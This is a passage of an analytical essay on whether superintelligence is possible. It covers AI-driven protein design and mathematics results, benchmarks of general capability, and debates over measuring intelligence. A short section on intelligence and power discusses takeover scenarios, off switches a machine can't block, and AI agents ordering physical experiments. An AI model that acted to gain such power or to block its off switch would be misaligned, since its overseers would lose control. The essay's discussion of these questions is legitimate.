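Anthropic measured a later stage of research in *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026). Two Claude models designed minibinders, small proteins that attach to a target protein, for 15 targets. Drugs often work this way. The models used specialised design and structure-prediction programs and received no scientific help from people after the first prompt. They finished their designs in 24 or 48 hours, a job that usually takes a specialist weeks or months for each target.

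Two outside companies then spent weeks making and testing 1,320 designs. Of these, 354 attached to their targets, including at least one for 14 of the 15 targets. The success rate was between 22% and 35%, depending on the model and the set-up, compared with a typical 10% to 15%. Claude's other 966 designs failed, but the companies could test them all in the same round instead of one after another.

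Nobody could have identified the failures by thought alone. None of the 90 designs targeting one bacterial protein clearly worked. For a protein involved in inflammation, the generally less capable model succeeded where the more capable one failed, and Anthropic doesn't know why. The company also stresses that finding a protein that binds tightly is only the first step towards a drug.

If designing proteins takes four weeks and testing them takes three, cutting the design time to two days makes each round about twice as fast. Further gains have to come from fewer rounds or faster testing. In *Arc Discoveries*, Collison describes a program for designing antibodies that could reduce the number of candidates a laboratory has to screen from thousands to perhaps a few dozen. Testing is getting faster too. Adaptyv, one of the companies that tested Claude's proteins, says its automated equipment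 runs experiments many times faster than scientists working by hand.

Some laboratory delays have little to do with the physical world. In Anthropic's second experiment, Claude analysed raw measurements of a chemical sample to check its structure and purity. Such measurements take only a few minutes. Claude processed them in 23 and 19 minutes, and its purity figure was 96.4%, against the laboratory's 96.33%. The laboratory's report arrived four days after the first measurement, mainly because its chemists analyse one molecule at a time and have other work to do. Kelly's argument about slow cells doesn't apply to this kind of waiting. Fortune's *Anthropic announces partnerships with Allen Institute and Howard Hughes Medical Institute* (2026) describes Anthropic's view that AI may matter most in such unglamorous work between discoveries.

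AI systems can also choose experiments as the results come in. In February 2026 OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported connecting GPT-5 to an automated laboratory to find a cheaper way of making a protein in a mixture of molecules taken from cells. GPT-5 proposed thousands of recipes, robots tried them, and the model used the results to plan the next batch. After six rounds and more than 36,000 reactions, the cost had fallen by 40%. The model needed a great many trials, so the result is little evidence that thinking can replace experiments. It fits Anissimov's picture better, because the trials ran in parallel and a machine chose them.

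According to R&D World, Zubair Jandali, who leads Anthropic's commercial work in health care and the life sciences, said in 2026 that Claude could "run the work" of life-science research instead of just helping with it. Claude came close to running the design of the proteins, but people and machines at other companies did the physical tests.

### The disputed discovery

On 23 September 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude had discovered a molecular system resembling part of CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that biologists adapted to edit genes. Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026) describes the search. About 950 Claude agents worked for 21 hours on a DNA database. They collected over 200,000 reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA, and narrowed them down to 3,500 candidate systems. They then wrote reports on the best 20.

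One of them, in viruses that infect bacteria, combines a known enzyme with a neighbouring gene and a long row of evenly spaced DNA repeats. CRISPR has a similar row of repeats, and the DNA between them guides its enzyme to a target. Human scientists tested the new system in the laboratory and found that, during an infection, cells copied the repeats into distinct short pieces of RNA. This suggests that the repeats have a function, but in October nobody knew what it was or had shown that the system could edit genes.

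Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did his doctorate at the University of Copenhagen, said that his unpublished work contained "essentially the same finding". He had kept drafts and analyses in a private Claude account. According to Perfil's *Claude encontró una estructura genética de función desconocida en ciertos virus* (2026), the researchers who dispute that Anthropic was first say they have studied these structures since 2022. Anthropic said that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team couldn't read them. Mestre doesn't accuse the company of deliberately taking his work. He thinks it's more likely that people guided the search more than the announcement implied.

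Anthropic says people supplied only the first prompt and the later laboratory work. Ilya Finkelstein, a biologist at the University of Texas at Austin, told reporters that such systems are very good at "grunt work when orchestrated by experts". He noted that four of the six authors are senior molecular biologists. Because Mestre hasn't published his work, outsiders can't yet compare the two findings.

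If the agents did find the pattern independently, they took 21 hours to notice something in data that people already had, which Anissimov thinks a better mind could do often. But the next steps may take much longer. Japanese researchers reported CRISPR's repeats in 1987. Experiments in 2007 showed that they help bacteria resist viruses, and the gene-editing tool followed in 2012. Regulators first approved a treatment based on it in 2023, 36 years after the first report. Even if AI had spotted the repeats on the day somebody sequenced them, it would have saved little of that time unless it had also sped up the experiments. Gustavo Sudre of King's College London similarly argues in Recul that most of the work lies between an "interesting pattern" and "useful knowledge".

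### Intelligence and power

Kelly and Geist argue that a superintelligence would have to wait for experiments. Davis doubts that a large gain in intelligence must bring a large gain in power, and that doubt would remain even if the machine waited for the results.

Human history gives him some support. People's brains have changed little in the past 50,000 years, but they have gained far more power over the world through tools, records and large-scale cooperation, which each generation could build on. The Greeks who made the Antikythera mechanism, a geared astronomical calculator from about 100 BC, were presumably as intelligent as the clockmakers who matched it 1,400 years later. Anissimov uses this gap to argue that people are slow to see what is possible, but it also suggests that intelligence achieves little without a society able to use it.

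The same history can support Bostrom. A superintelligence would not have to start in the Stone Age, because it could use all the tools and records people have already made. Building these up also required human intelligence, since no other animal has accumulated knowledge on anything like the same scale. Davis has shown that power needn't rise in proportion to intelligence, but a machine could gain a dangerous amount of power even if the two don't rise in proportion.

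A machine's power also depends on what people connect it to. Davis recommends that conventional, well-understood programs should control power grids and nuclear weapons, and that every robot should have an off switch it can't block. Laboratories, however, are giving AI more access to the physical world. Adaptyv lets AI agents as well as people send it protein designs over the internet, so an agent can order some physical experiments without having a laboratory or a body. The experiments still take time, and the company can refuse an order.

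None of these limits would stop a machine from being superintelligent. Bostrom defines superintelligence by cognitive performance, and a machine could plan experiments far better than any scientist and still have to wait for the results. The need for experiments is therefore a good objection to predictions of a takeover within days that depends on new physical technology, but not to the possibility of superintelligence. It also doesn't apply to work that needs no laboratory, such as mathematics.

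## From single tasks to general capability

A program that could prove any theorem but do nothing else would still be narrow. Bostrom's definition of superintelligence covers virtually all domains, so a superintelligence would need general capability, meaning that a single system could do many kinds of task well, including unfamiliar ones. For decades AI researchers had only narrow successes, and critics argued that these were no sign of progress toward general capability.

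### Why one success proved so little

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who criticised AI from the 1960s onwards, accused researchers of the "first-step fallacy", a term he took from the philosopher and linguist Yehoshua Bar-Hillel. The fallacy is to assume that AI research has been moving along a continuum that ends in true AI, so that any improvement in a program is progress towards it. Dreyfus's brother Stuart, an engineer, compared this to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was "making progress towards landing on the moon".

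*Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021) gives IBM's Watson as an example. Watson beat two champions at the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, and IBM called it "a first step into cognitive systems". But its skill at quiz questions did not lead to success in medicine. The MD Anderson Cancer Center in Texas spent about $62 million trying to turn Watson into an adviser on cancer treatment, then shelved the project without having used it on patients.

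The roboticist Hans Moravec noticed in 1988 that computers could match adults at intelligence tests or draughts far more easily than they could match a one-year-old at seeing and moving around. He explained this observation, now called Moravec's paradox, by arguing that animals' senses and movement evolved over about a billion years, while deliberate reasoning is recent. People see and walk without effort, so they don't notice how difficult these things are. The gap was still visible in 2016, when DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol but a member of its team had to sit at the board and place the stones for it. If the tasks that impress people most are among the easier ones for a machine, then beating a champion is weak evidence of the other abilities that make up intelligence.

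Mitchell, an AI researcher at the Santa Fe Institute, lists the first-step fallacy and the neglect of Moravec's paradox among four fallacies that make people overconfident about AI. Another is the "wishful mnemonic", McDermott's term for a name that assumes an ability the program has yet to show. Mitchell applies the term to the names of tests too. When a program beats people on a "reading comprehension" test, journalists report that computers read better than people, although the program may have learned a shortcut. In 2019 Tom McCoy and colleagues gave the language model BERT sentences such as "The doctor was paid by the actor" and asked whether this meant that the doctor paid the actor. BERT usually answered yes, because it had learned that two sentences with the same words tend to agree, a shortcut that worked well on the standard test.

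Mitchell also objects to the idea that intelligence is all in the brain. Some forecasters estimate the brain's computing power and expect a machine with the same power and the right software to match a person, even without a body. Mitchell cites evidence from psychology and neuroscience that people build even abstract concepts on bodily experience. But this evidence is about human minds, and other kinds of mind might not need a body. Mitchell concludes only that it is "not at all clear" that intelligence can exist apart from emotions, desires and common sense.

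### One model for many tasks

For most of the period these critics wrote about, each impressive program did one job. AlphaGo played Go, for example, and predicting the shapes of proteins took a separate program, AlphaFold. Language models are different because developers train a single network on text about almost everything, and users can then describe a new task to it in words.

OpenAI's GPT-3 already showed this in 2020. Its developers told it that to "farduddle" means to jump up and down really fast, and asked for a sentence using the word. It wrote one about a little sister who got excited and started doing "crazy farduddles". Nobody had trained it on this word. But it got only about 9% of five-digit additions right.

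Another of Mitchell's examples of the first-step fallacy is the description of GPT-3 as a "step toward general intelligence." The warning was reasonable in 2021, but GPT-3 turned out to be a better first step than Watson. Developers kept its basic method, made the models larger and added reinforcement learning. The models improved at writing, programming, mathematics and science at the same time. In 2026 Claude models designed proteins, planned AI experiments and helped prove a famous theorem. Unlike Watson's owners, their developers didn't have to rebuild them for each job.

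Humanity's Last Exam measures some of this breadth. Long Phan and colleagues introduced it in January 2025, with about 2,500 questions that experts had written on the hardest parts of their subjects. One question is how many pairs of tendons a small bone in a hummingbird's tail supports. The best model in their paper, *Humanity's Last Exam*, scored 8%. By November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 74.2%, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*.

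The rise exaggerates the improvement somewhat. Phan and colleagues had thrown out questions that the models of the time could answer, so those models were bound to score badly. Claude Fable 5.2 also used tools, while the models of early 2025 did not. Still, a program that had mastered only one subject couldn't get 74% on a test that ranges from ancient languages to chemistry. But the questions all have short, known answers, so the test doesn't measure whether a model can discover something new.

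### New mathematics

Mathematics gives the clearest evidence that models can. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that a language model first settled a fairly well-known open problem in May 2026. The task in this problem, Paul Erdős's unit distance problem of 1946, was to find how many pairs among n points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. Placing the points in a row, one unit apart, gives n − 1 such pairs. A square grid gives more, with 180 pairs for ten rows of ten points and almost two pairs per point when the grid is very large.

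Erdős found that other grids do slightly better, and conjectured that nothing does much better. He proposed that for any fixed number δ above zero, the number of pairs stays below n<sup>1+δ</sup> once n is large enough. An internal OpenAI model disproved this by finding an infinite family of arrangements with n<sup>1+δ</sup> pairs for a fixed δ above zero, as noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* describes.

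Harder problems soon followed. In September OpenAI's model proved that the Navier–Stokes equations can "blow up", which means they sometimes give a fluid infinite speed, as Scientific American explains. In October OpenAI released 706 significant results at once. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics, which dates from 1859.

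The hypothesis concerns the zeta function. For large enough values of s, this is the sum

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2<sup>s</sup> + 1/3<sup>s</sup> + 1/4<sup>s</sup> + …,

and mathematicians have a standard way of extending it to other complex numbers. (A complex number has two parts, real and imaginary.) The function equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. Bernhard Riemann proposed that every other zero has a real part of exactly ½.

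The positions of the zeros determine how evenly the prime numbers are spread. A standard formula estimates that there are about 455 million primes below 10 billion, which is about 3,100 too many. Lowell Schoenfeld showed in 1976 that if the hypothesis is true, the formula's error for primes below x is always less than √x ln x/(8π) once x passes 2,657. For 10 billion, this limit is about 92,000. The new proof shows that the limit holds unconditionally.

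Alpöge released the proof as 17 million lines of code in Lean, a proof-checking language. Independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day with several checking programs. People can therefore be sure the proof is correct before they understand it. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard as saying that "we don't even know why the theorem is true".

Alpöge worked with Claude and chose the direction of the search, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026). He began with a simpler setting, then moved to another where he thought he could combine two ideas. He credits Claude with an important late suggestion and wrote that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". In an earlier attempt, which Anthropic described in August, Claude failed to settle the hypothesis but produced a smaller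 new result about the zeta function. Alpöge's guidance may explain part of the difference between the two attempts.

These results settle the question behind Geist's remark that neural networks had "yet to demonstrate the same sort of reasoning" as EURISKO. EURISKO never found a powerful new rule for mathematics. Lean is a symbolic program, but it only checks each step. In these cases neural networks found many of the steps, including some that mathematicians had failed to find for generations.

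### Easy questions that models get wrong

Taken alone, though, the mathematical results are open to the first-step objection, because a model could be superb at mathematics and poor at tasks that most people find easy. In November 2026, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google tested for this in *Humanity's First Exam*, using 544 questions such as how many of the mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. They grouped the questions into 136 families of four, each with one original question and three close variants.

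They gave each question to 18 models six times. They measured the share of single answers that were right and estimated how often a model would get all four questions in a family right on four tries each, which takes 16 correct answers. This standard is so strict that one wrong answer in a model's 24 tries at a family lowers its score for that family from 100% to 33%, because only a third of the ways to pick four of the six tries at the missed question leave out the mistake.

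| Model | Right on a single try | Right on all 16 tries |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |

The five best models scored between 96% and 98% on single tries and averaged 86% when they had to be right every time. If mistakes were random, a model that was right 97.8% of the time would get 16 answers in a row right only 70% of the time. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 92.4%, so it must repeatedly get the same few questions wrong.

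Kelly and colleagues conclude that the leading models rarely fail for lack of ability, because they almost always get at least one of the 16 tries right. This is too generous, since a model can meet that standard by answering one variant correctly and failing the other three every time. Across the 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong on all six tries, which looks more like a missing ability than carelessness.

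Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. The models misjudged positions and directions, or miscounted objects, especially when one object partly hid another, as with keys on a ring. Extra reasoning did little to prevent these errors. When Gemini 4 Carbon reasoned less, the share of tasks it got right on every try fell by 42 percentage points for mathematical and rule-following tasks but by only 3 for visual ones. In another 8% of wrong answers, the model accepted a false premise or gave the textbook answer to a well-known puzzle with an important detail changed.

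The study also provides unusually direct support for Moravec's paradox. People did worst on the mathematical and logical questions and best on the visual ones, while the models did the reverse.

But the results don't show that models are generally worse than people at easy questions. Individual people working without tools got 90.8% of the original questions right, which is less than the best models got on a single try. If people's mistakes were random, one person would get all four questions in a family right only about 68% of the time. Kelly and colleagues didn't test people on the variants or on repeated tries, so nobody knows how consistent people are compared with the models.

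The choice of questions also matters. At least one model had got each question wrong while the researchers were writing the test, so the test concentrates on models' weak points. *HumanVQA* (2026), which compared people and models on existing sets of questions about pictures, found a more even balance. Gemini 3.8 Flash, which came thirteenth of the 18 models in Kelly and colleagues' test, missed 28 questions that people got right, but every model in the study got at least 32 right that people missed. Of the 518 questions that people found easy, only two were missed by nine or more of the eleven strongest models.

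### Unfamiliar games and real kitchens

General capability includes handling unfamiliar tasks. In 2019 François Chollet, who had earlier argued against an intelligence explosion, proposed measuring intelligence by how efficiently a system learns new skills rather than how many it already has. Each puzzle in his test, ARC-AGI, gives a few examples of a coloured grid before and after a change. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid.

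Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that the winner of that year's contest scored 91.25% on the second version of these puzzles, compared with 24.03% for the previous winner. This is weaker evidence of general capability than Chollet might have hoped, because the contestants built specialised programs for this contest.

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the grids with small video games that have no instructions. A player has to discover the rules and the goal by trying things. Ordinary language models did badly at first. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) described the company's surprise at the low scores of GPT-5.6 Sol. That model had proved the cycle double cover conjecture, an old problem about loops in networks, but it couldn't get past the first level of a simple puzzle game.

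Part of the cause was that the official test set-up did not keep the model's earlier reasoning between moves. When OpenAI let the model keep this reasoning, and compress it when it became too long, the model solved all six levels of the game.

Later scores still depended on the set-up. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the model's September score as 62.7% with the standard set-up, in which a model can carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep. It scored 99.9% with an adapter for its developer's own software, according to EconoTimes (2026). Faisal reports that its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 100% with an adapter. The higher figures are the better guide to what the models can do, though the lower one shows how much they still depend on the software around them.

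Robots made slower progress. Mitchell begins her paper with failed predictions that self-driving cars would be common by 2020. By April 2025 the American company Waymo was giving more than 250,000 paid driverless rides a week, though only in a few cities. Household work was harder. That same month the company Physical Intelligence showed a robot cleaning kitchens and bedrooms in homes it had never seen, but it often made mistakes. In a contest later that year with 50 simulated household chores, the winning program scored 26%, including partial credit for unfinished chores.

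One reason robots lag behind language models is that they have less data to learn from. The internet holds a vast amount of text, but there is no comparable record of the forces and movements involved in washing a pan. Moravec would have expected this lag. A machine could surpass every scientist at thinking without being able to wash a pan, so the lag matters less for superintelligence than it seems.

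### A score for general intelligence

In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) tried to combine breadth and unevenness in one measure. They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI whose thinking is at least as versatile and proficient as that of a well-educated adult. They took ten broad abilities from a leading theory of human intelligence, adapted tests that psychologists use on people, and made each ability worth up to 10 points, so a score of 100 would mean AGI. They deliberately left out physical skills.

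| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

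GPT-5 is more than a year old, so its scores no longer describe the best models, but its zero for storing memories is still worth attention. A human assistant gets better at a job over months by remembering what went wrong. A language model's parameters normally stay fixed after training, so it can use a new fact while that fact is in its input, but loses it afterwards unless other software stores it.

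In *From Checklists to Clusters*, Reynolds (2025) objects to giving every ability the same weight. A system that can't retain anything new loses only 10 points, although it would struggle with almost any long job. Reynolds also regards long inputs and external databases as ways to fake a lasting memory. That seems too strict for judging what a system can do, since people also rely on notebooks. But notes are a poor substitute for some kinds of learning, such as learning to play the violin.

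*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) proposes another way of combining the scores, one that gives more importance to weak abilities. If s<sub>1</sub> to s<sub>10</sub> are the ten scores as fractions of the maximum, the general formula is

AGI<sub>p</sub> = ((s<sub>1</sub><sup>p</sup> + … + s<sub>10</sub><sup>p</sup>)/10)<sup>1/p</sup>.

When p is 1, this is the ordinary average, and GPT-5 scores 57%. When p is 0.5, GPT-5 scores 49%. As p approaches 0, the formula becomes the geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root, so a single zero makes the overall score zero.

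The geometric mean has its own problem. If GPT-5's score for storing memories rose from 0 to 1 point out of 10, its geometric mean would jump from 0% to 49%, while its ordinary average would rise only from 57% to 58%. Neither change seems to describe well a model that had gone from remembering nothing to remembering a little. The list of ten scores is more informative than any total for deciding whether a system has general capability.

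### What survives of the objection

The original objection was that AI's successes were narrow and so were not evidence of general capability. This no longer works against language models, because a single model now performs well in many unrelated fields. The remaining objection is that ability in one field is limited evidence of ability in another. Proving the Riemann hypothesis would be very strong evidence of ability in mathematics, but much weaker evidence of ability to run a hospital.

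It is disputed how much weaker AI will be at tasks whose results are hard to test. Williams suggests that AI models might solve the hardest mathematical problems and still "struggle to plan a wedding or produce a podcast". Yudkowsky, quoted in Mowshowitz (2026), *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, expects the same methods to "make AI very good at anything you can definitely test", including AI research. The two views are compatible, because a program can check a proof but no program can check whether a wedding was well planned. Williams and Yudkowsky disagree about how much important work can be checked as a proof can.

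Many of the known weaknesses are easy to test, so by Yudkowsky's argument they should shrink, and there is some evidence that they do. On the visual questions in Kelly and colleagues' test, Claude Fable 5.1 got every try right for 30.5% of the families, and Claude Fable 5.2 did so for 62.4%. Researchers had finished collecting the questions before either model came out, so the improvement isn't just an effect of choosing questions that older models failed. But judgement about a plan that takes five years to succeed or fail is much harder to train and measure.

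The remaining objection also sets a reasonable standard of proof. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) recommends testing AI systems on ten mental faculties and comparing each result with those of a sample of people, so that a high score in one faculty can't hide a low score in another. A superintelligence would have to do far better than people on nearly all of them. An average score couldn't establish this because it could conceal a serious gap, such as still miscounting the keys on a ring.

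Some critics think such gaps have deeper causes. In *What General Intelligence Requires*, Bakshi (2026) argues that better test scores don't show that a system meets the requirements for general intelligence. Bakshi lists 23 requirements, such as connecting words to the things they describe, and argues that progress on one kind of requirement doesn't carry over to the others, so neither larger models nor any single new design could be enough. But an unmet requirement matters for superintelligence only if it makes a machine perform worse at something, and testing could reveal that failure. Even if Bakshi is right that no single advance is enough, developers could still reach general intelligence through several.

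## Whether intelligence is a single quantity

People often talk about superintelligence as if intelligence were a single quantity, like height, that a machine could have more of than a person. Davis accused Bostrom of assuming that intelligence is a "potentially infinite quantity" with a single well-defined value. Davis accepts that a few things connected with intelligence, such as processing speed and memory size, can be measured this way. But nobody knows how these relate to intelligence, and comparing animals can't tell us because there is no useful measure of intelligence across species.

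Kevin Kelly went further in 2017 on his site, The Technium, calling "smarter than humans" a meaningless concept. He asked how anyone would rank a parrot, a dolphin, a horse, a squirrel and an octopus. A squirrel can remember for years where it buried several thousand acorns, which no person could do, but is much worse than people at most other things. Kelly compared minds to symphonies, which differ in pitch and tempo as well as loudness.

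Kelly also argues that every physical quantity has a limit, so intelligence probably has one too, and he asks why humans couldn't already have reached it. But he also says that calculators and search engines already exceed people at arithmetic and memory, which means people are not at the limit in those abilities. A limit far above us would not conflict with Bostrom's view, since he also says that intelligence can't be infinite.

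### Bostrom's equation

The charge has most force against Bostrom's chapter on how fast a machine might improve. It uses the equation

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance,

or dI/dt = O/R. Optimization power is the amount of skilled effort that goes into improving the machine, whether from people or from the machine itself. Recalcitrance is how strongly the machine resists improvement.

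Suppose the machine does nearly all the work, so that the effort is proportional to its intelligence, O = cI. If recalcitrance R is constant, then dI/dt = (c/R)I, and intelligence I grows exponentially. If recalcitrance is proportional to intelligence, growth is linear. If recalcitrance is inversely proportional to intelligence, growth is hyperbolic.

But these results depend on the units. Someone could just as well measure intelligence by J = ln I, which ranks every machine in the same order. With constant recalcitrance, I grows exponentially but J grows at the constant rate c/R. As Walsh remarks, exponential growth is linear on a logarithmic scale. Changing the units can even remove the infinity in hyperbolic growth. If I = 1/(1 − t), then 1 − 1/I equals t, which rises steadily to 1.

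Saying that a machine's recalcitrance is constant means little unless there is a reason to prefer one scale for measuring intelligence. The date on which a machine first proves a certain theorem, by contrast, does not depend on the scale.

MIRI defends Bostrom by noting that he calls the single dimension a simplification and the equations "intended for illustration only". In one of his examples, the machine's intelligence reaches infinity after 18 months, but he adds that physical limits would slow it before then. Davis had expected this defence and argues that Bostrom's case for a fast transition is much weaker without the simplification.

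Davis takes his example from Bostrom, who borrowed it from Yudkowsky. On a scale of intelligence, the village idiot is just below Einstein, and a mouse is far below both. Bostrom concludes that AI will take much longer to get from mouse to human than from an average human to Einstein. Davis agrees that the gap between an average human and Einstein is small, but says this doesn't tell us how long it will take to cross, because scientists know less about what made Einstein exceptional than about the abilities that everyone shares.

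MIRI replies that a single generation of random genetic recombination can produce an Einstein, so engineers should be able to achieve much more. This is a good reason to think the difference in design is small, but a small difference can still be hard to find. AI has advanced slowly in some fields and quickly in others. In 1967 Mac Hack became the first chess program to play in human tournaments, at the level of a weak amateur, and computers took another 30 years to beat the world champion. In mathematics, language models went from failing at five-digit addition in 2020 to helping prove the Riemann hypothesis in 2026. Someone relying on the line from mouse to Einstein would have had no reason to expect 30 years in chess and six in mathematics.

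### A formula for intelligence

Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, and Marcus Hutter proposed a scale in 2007. They defined intelligence as an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments" and expressed this as

Υ(π) = Σ 2<sup>−K(μ)</sup> V(π, μ).

Here π is the agent, and μ is an environment that gives it observations and rewards. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, which ranges from 0 to 1. The sum covers every environment a computer could simulate. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that can simulate the environment, and each extra bit in that program's length halves the environment's weight in the sum.

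Suppose there were only three environments, with complexities of 2, 3 and 10 bits. Their weights would be 0.25, 0.125 and about 0.001. An agent that earned 0.8 in each of the two simple environments and nothing in the complex one would score 0.3. An agent that earned 0.7 in the simple ones and a perfect 1 in the complex one would score only 0.26. An environment in which the agent runs a company would take a program far longer than 10 bits to describe, so the formula gives it almost no weight compared with tiny puzzles.

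Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence is a single number, and it is finite because the weights add up to at most 1. But nobody can use it to measure a real machine, because no program can work out K for every environment and K also depends on the programming language. In 2015 Jan Leike and Hutter showed that for any agent a computer can run, some choice of language gives it a score as close to the maximum as you like.

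In December 2025, Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, argued publicly over a similar question about how many tasks should count. LeCun said there is no such thing as general intelligence, because human intelligence is highly specialised. Hassabis replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He accepted that any finite system has to specialise to some extent, but said a brain could in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data.

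LeCun answered that the disagreement was largely about words, and gave an example from vision. The optic nerve has about a million fibres. If each is either on or off, there are 2<sup>1,000,000</sup> possible signals, or about 10<sup>301,030</sup>. There are 2 to the power of 10<sup>301,030</sup> possible rules that answer yes or no to every signal. Even if describing a brain's wiring took 10<sup>16</sup> bits, brains could follow at most 2 to the power of 10<sup>16</sup> of these rules, a vanishingly small share.

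The arithmetic is right, but nearly all of those rules are long lists of arbitrary answers that nobody would want. Legg and Hutter's formula would give them almost no weight. Bostrom's definition excludes them too, because it covers only domains of interest and compares machines with people. If people are specialised, a machine only has to beat them at their specialities. LeCun himself expects machines to eventually surpass people in every domain where people are intelligent.

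### The general factor

Psychologists study whether intelligence is a single quantity by checking whether scores on different tests rise and fall together. In 1904 Charles Spearman reported that schoolchildren who did well in one subject tended to do well in others. He explained this by a general factor, now called g, that contributes to performance on every kind of mental test.

The size of such a factor depends on how strongly the tests correlate. If there are n tests and every pair has the correlation r, the best single summary score accounts for

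(1 + (n − 1)r)/n

of the variation. For ten tests with a correlation of 0.4, this is 46%. In real sets of tests, g usually accounts for about 40% to 50% of the differences between people. The rest comes from narrower abilities and chance.

Researchers have looked for something similar in language models. Ryan Burnell and colleagues (2023) analysed 29 models on 27 tasks and found three factors rather than one: reasoning, comprehension and basic language modelling. Yangjun Ruan and colleagues (2024) studied a larger set of public models and found that a single pattern accounted for nearly 80% of the variation in their scores, and three patterns together for about 97%. Within each family of models, scores on the main pattern rose steadily with the logarithm of the computing used in training.

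The index that Ho and colleagues built from about 40 benchmarks starts by assuming one number per model, so it can't show that one number is enough. It fits the formula

score = 1/(1 + e<sup>−α(C − D)</sup>),

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. If α is 1, a model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. A model one unit below scores 27%, and a model two units above scores 88%.

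A common factor is useful for prediction, because a new model that does well on several tests will probably do well on others like them. But it doesn't explain all the differences between models. In November 2025 Greg Burnham of Epoch AI found a second pattern, which he called "Claudiness". Models with a lot of it were good at carrying out tasks as agents but relatively weak at vision and advanced mathematics.

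A large common factor doesn't show that one thing inside the models produces all their abilities. Among children aged 3 to 18, height and vocabulary are strongly correlated because both increase with age. Training compute could play the same role as age among language models, since developers who spend more on training usually get better results on everything. Psychologists have a similar problem with g. In 1916 Godfrey Thomson showed that tests could correlate in the way Spearman found even if each drew on a different mixture of many independent abilities.

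The method also can't detect a weakness that every model shares. If all models score zero on a test of forming lasting memories, their scores on that test don't vary, so the test has no effect on the factor. A single factor could then account for 100% of the variation among models even if they all had the same serious weakness.

The factor also does not provide a unit of measurement. Lewis points out that the gaps between models on Ho and colleagues' index depend on the S-shaped curve in the formula, and that other curves could fit the scores about as well. The zero point is arbitrary too. GPT-5 first scored 2.7 on the index and now scores 150 because Epoch AI changed the scale. Epoch AI reports that the best models gained about 0.6 points a year on the original scale, roughly the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.

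Lewis compares this index with the length of the tasks that a model can complete, measured by how long they take people. The index has risen in a nearly straight line, while task length has risen exponentially. Lewis thinks the two graphs show essentially the same progress with different vertical axes. If task length measured capability directly, the step from Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 would be bigger than all the progress in AI before it, which is hard to believe. *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* recommends treating mixed sets of benchmarks as a loose ranking and not drawing conclusions from the shape of the curve.

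MIRI saw no obvious reason to expect that any single number would be as informative for AI as g is for humans. The 80% figure from Ruan and colleagues suggests that MIRI was too pessimistic about language models, at least on the tests that researchers give them. But Bostrom says that if we learned a future AI had an IQ of 6,455, we would have no idea what it could do, since it might just be extremely good at IQ tests.

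### Surpassing people without a scale

Yudkowsky and Soares (2025) argue in *Is “intelligence” a simple scalar quantity?* that it is not. They agree with Davis that more research or computing may not produce proportionally more intelligence, and that progress can hit bottlenecks. But they point out that animal intelligence isn't a single quantity either, and people are still far ahead of chimpanzees.

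Chimpanzees may be better than people at one kind of memory task, but this has given them no power over people. In 2007 Sana Inoue and Tetsuro Matsuzawa reported that a young chimpanzee named Ayumu was better than university students at remembering where numbers had flashed on a screen for a fifth of a second. Ayumu had practised much more, so the comparison may have been unfair.

A small example shows what anyone can say without a common scale. The numbers are invented, and a higher one just means better performance.

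| Ability | Person | Machine A | Machine B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Programming | 10 | 12 | 40 |
| Planning | 10 | 15 | 25 |
| Persuasion | 10 | 11 | 6 |

Machine A is better than the person at everything, no matter how important each ability is. Stretching or squeezing the scale for any ability can't change this, as long as better performance still gets a higher number.

Machine B is harder to judge. If all three abilities count equally, it averages 23.7 and the person 10. If persuasion counts for 90% and each of the others for 5%, Machine B averages only 8.65. There is also no neutral way to say which machine is more intelligent. Kelly is right about cases like these, but wrong that "smarter than humans" can never mean anything, because it has a clear meaning for Machine A.

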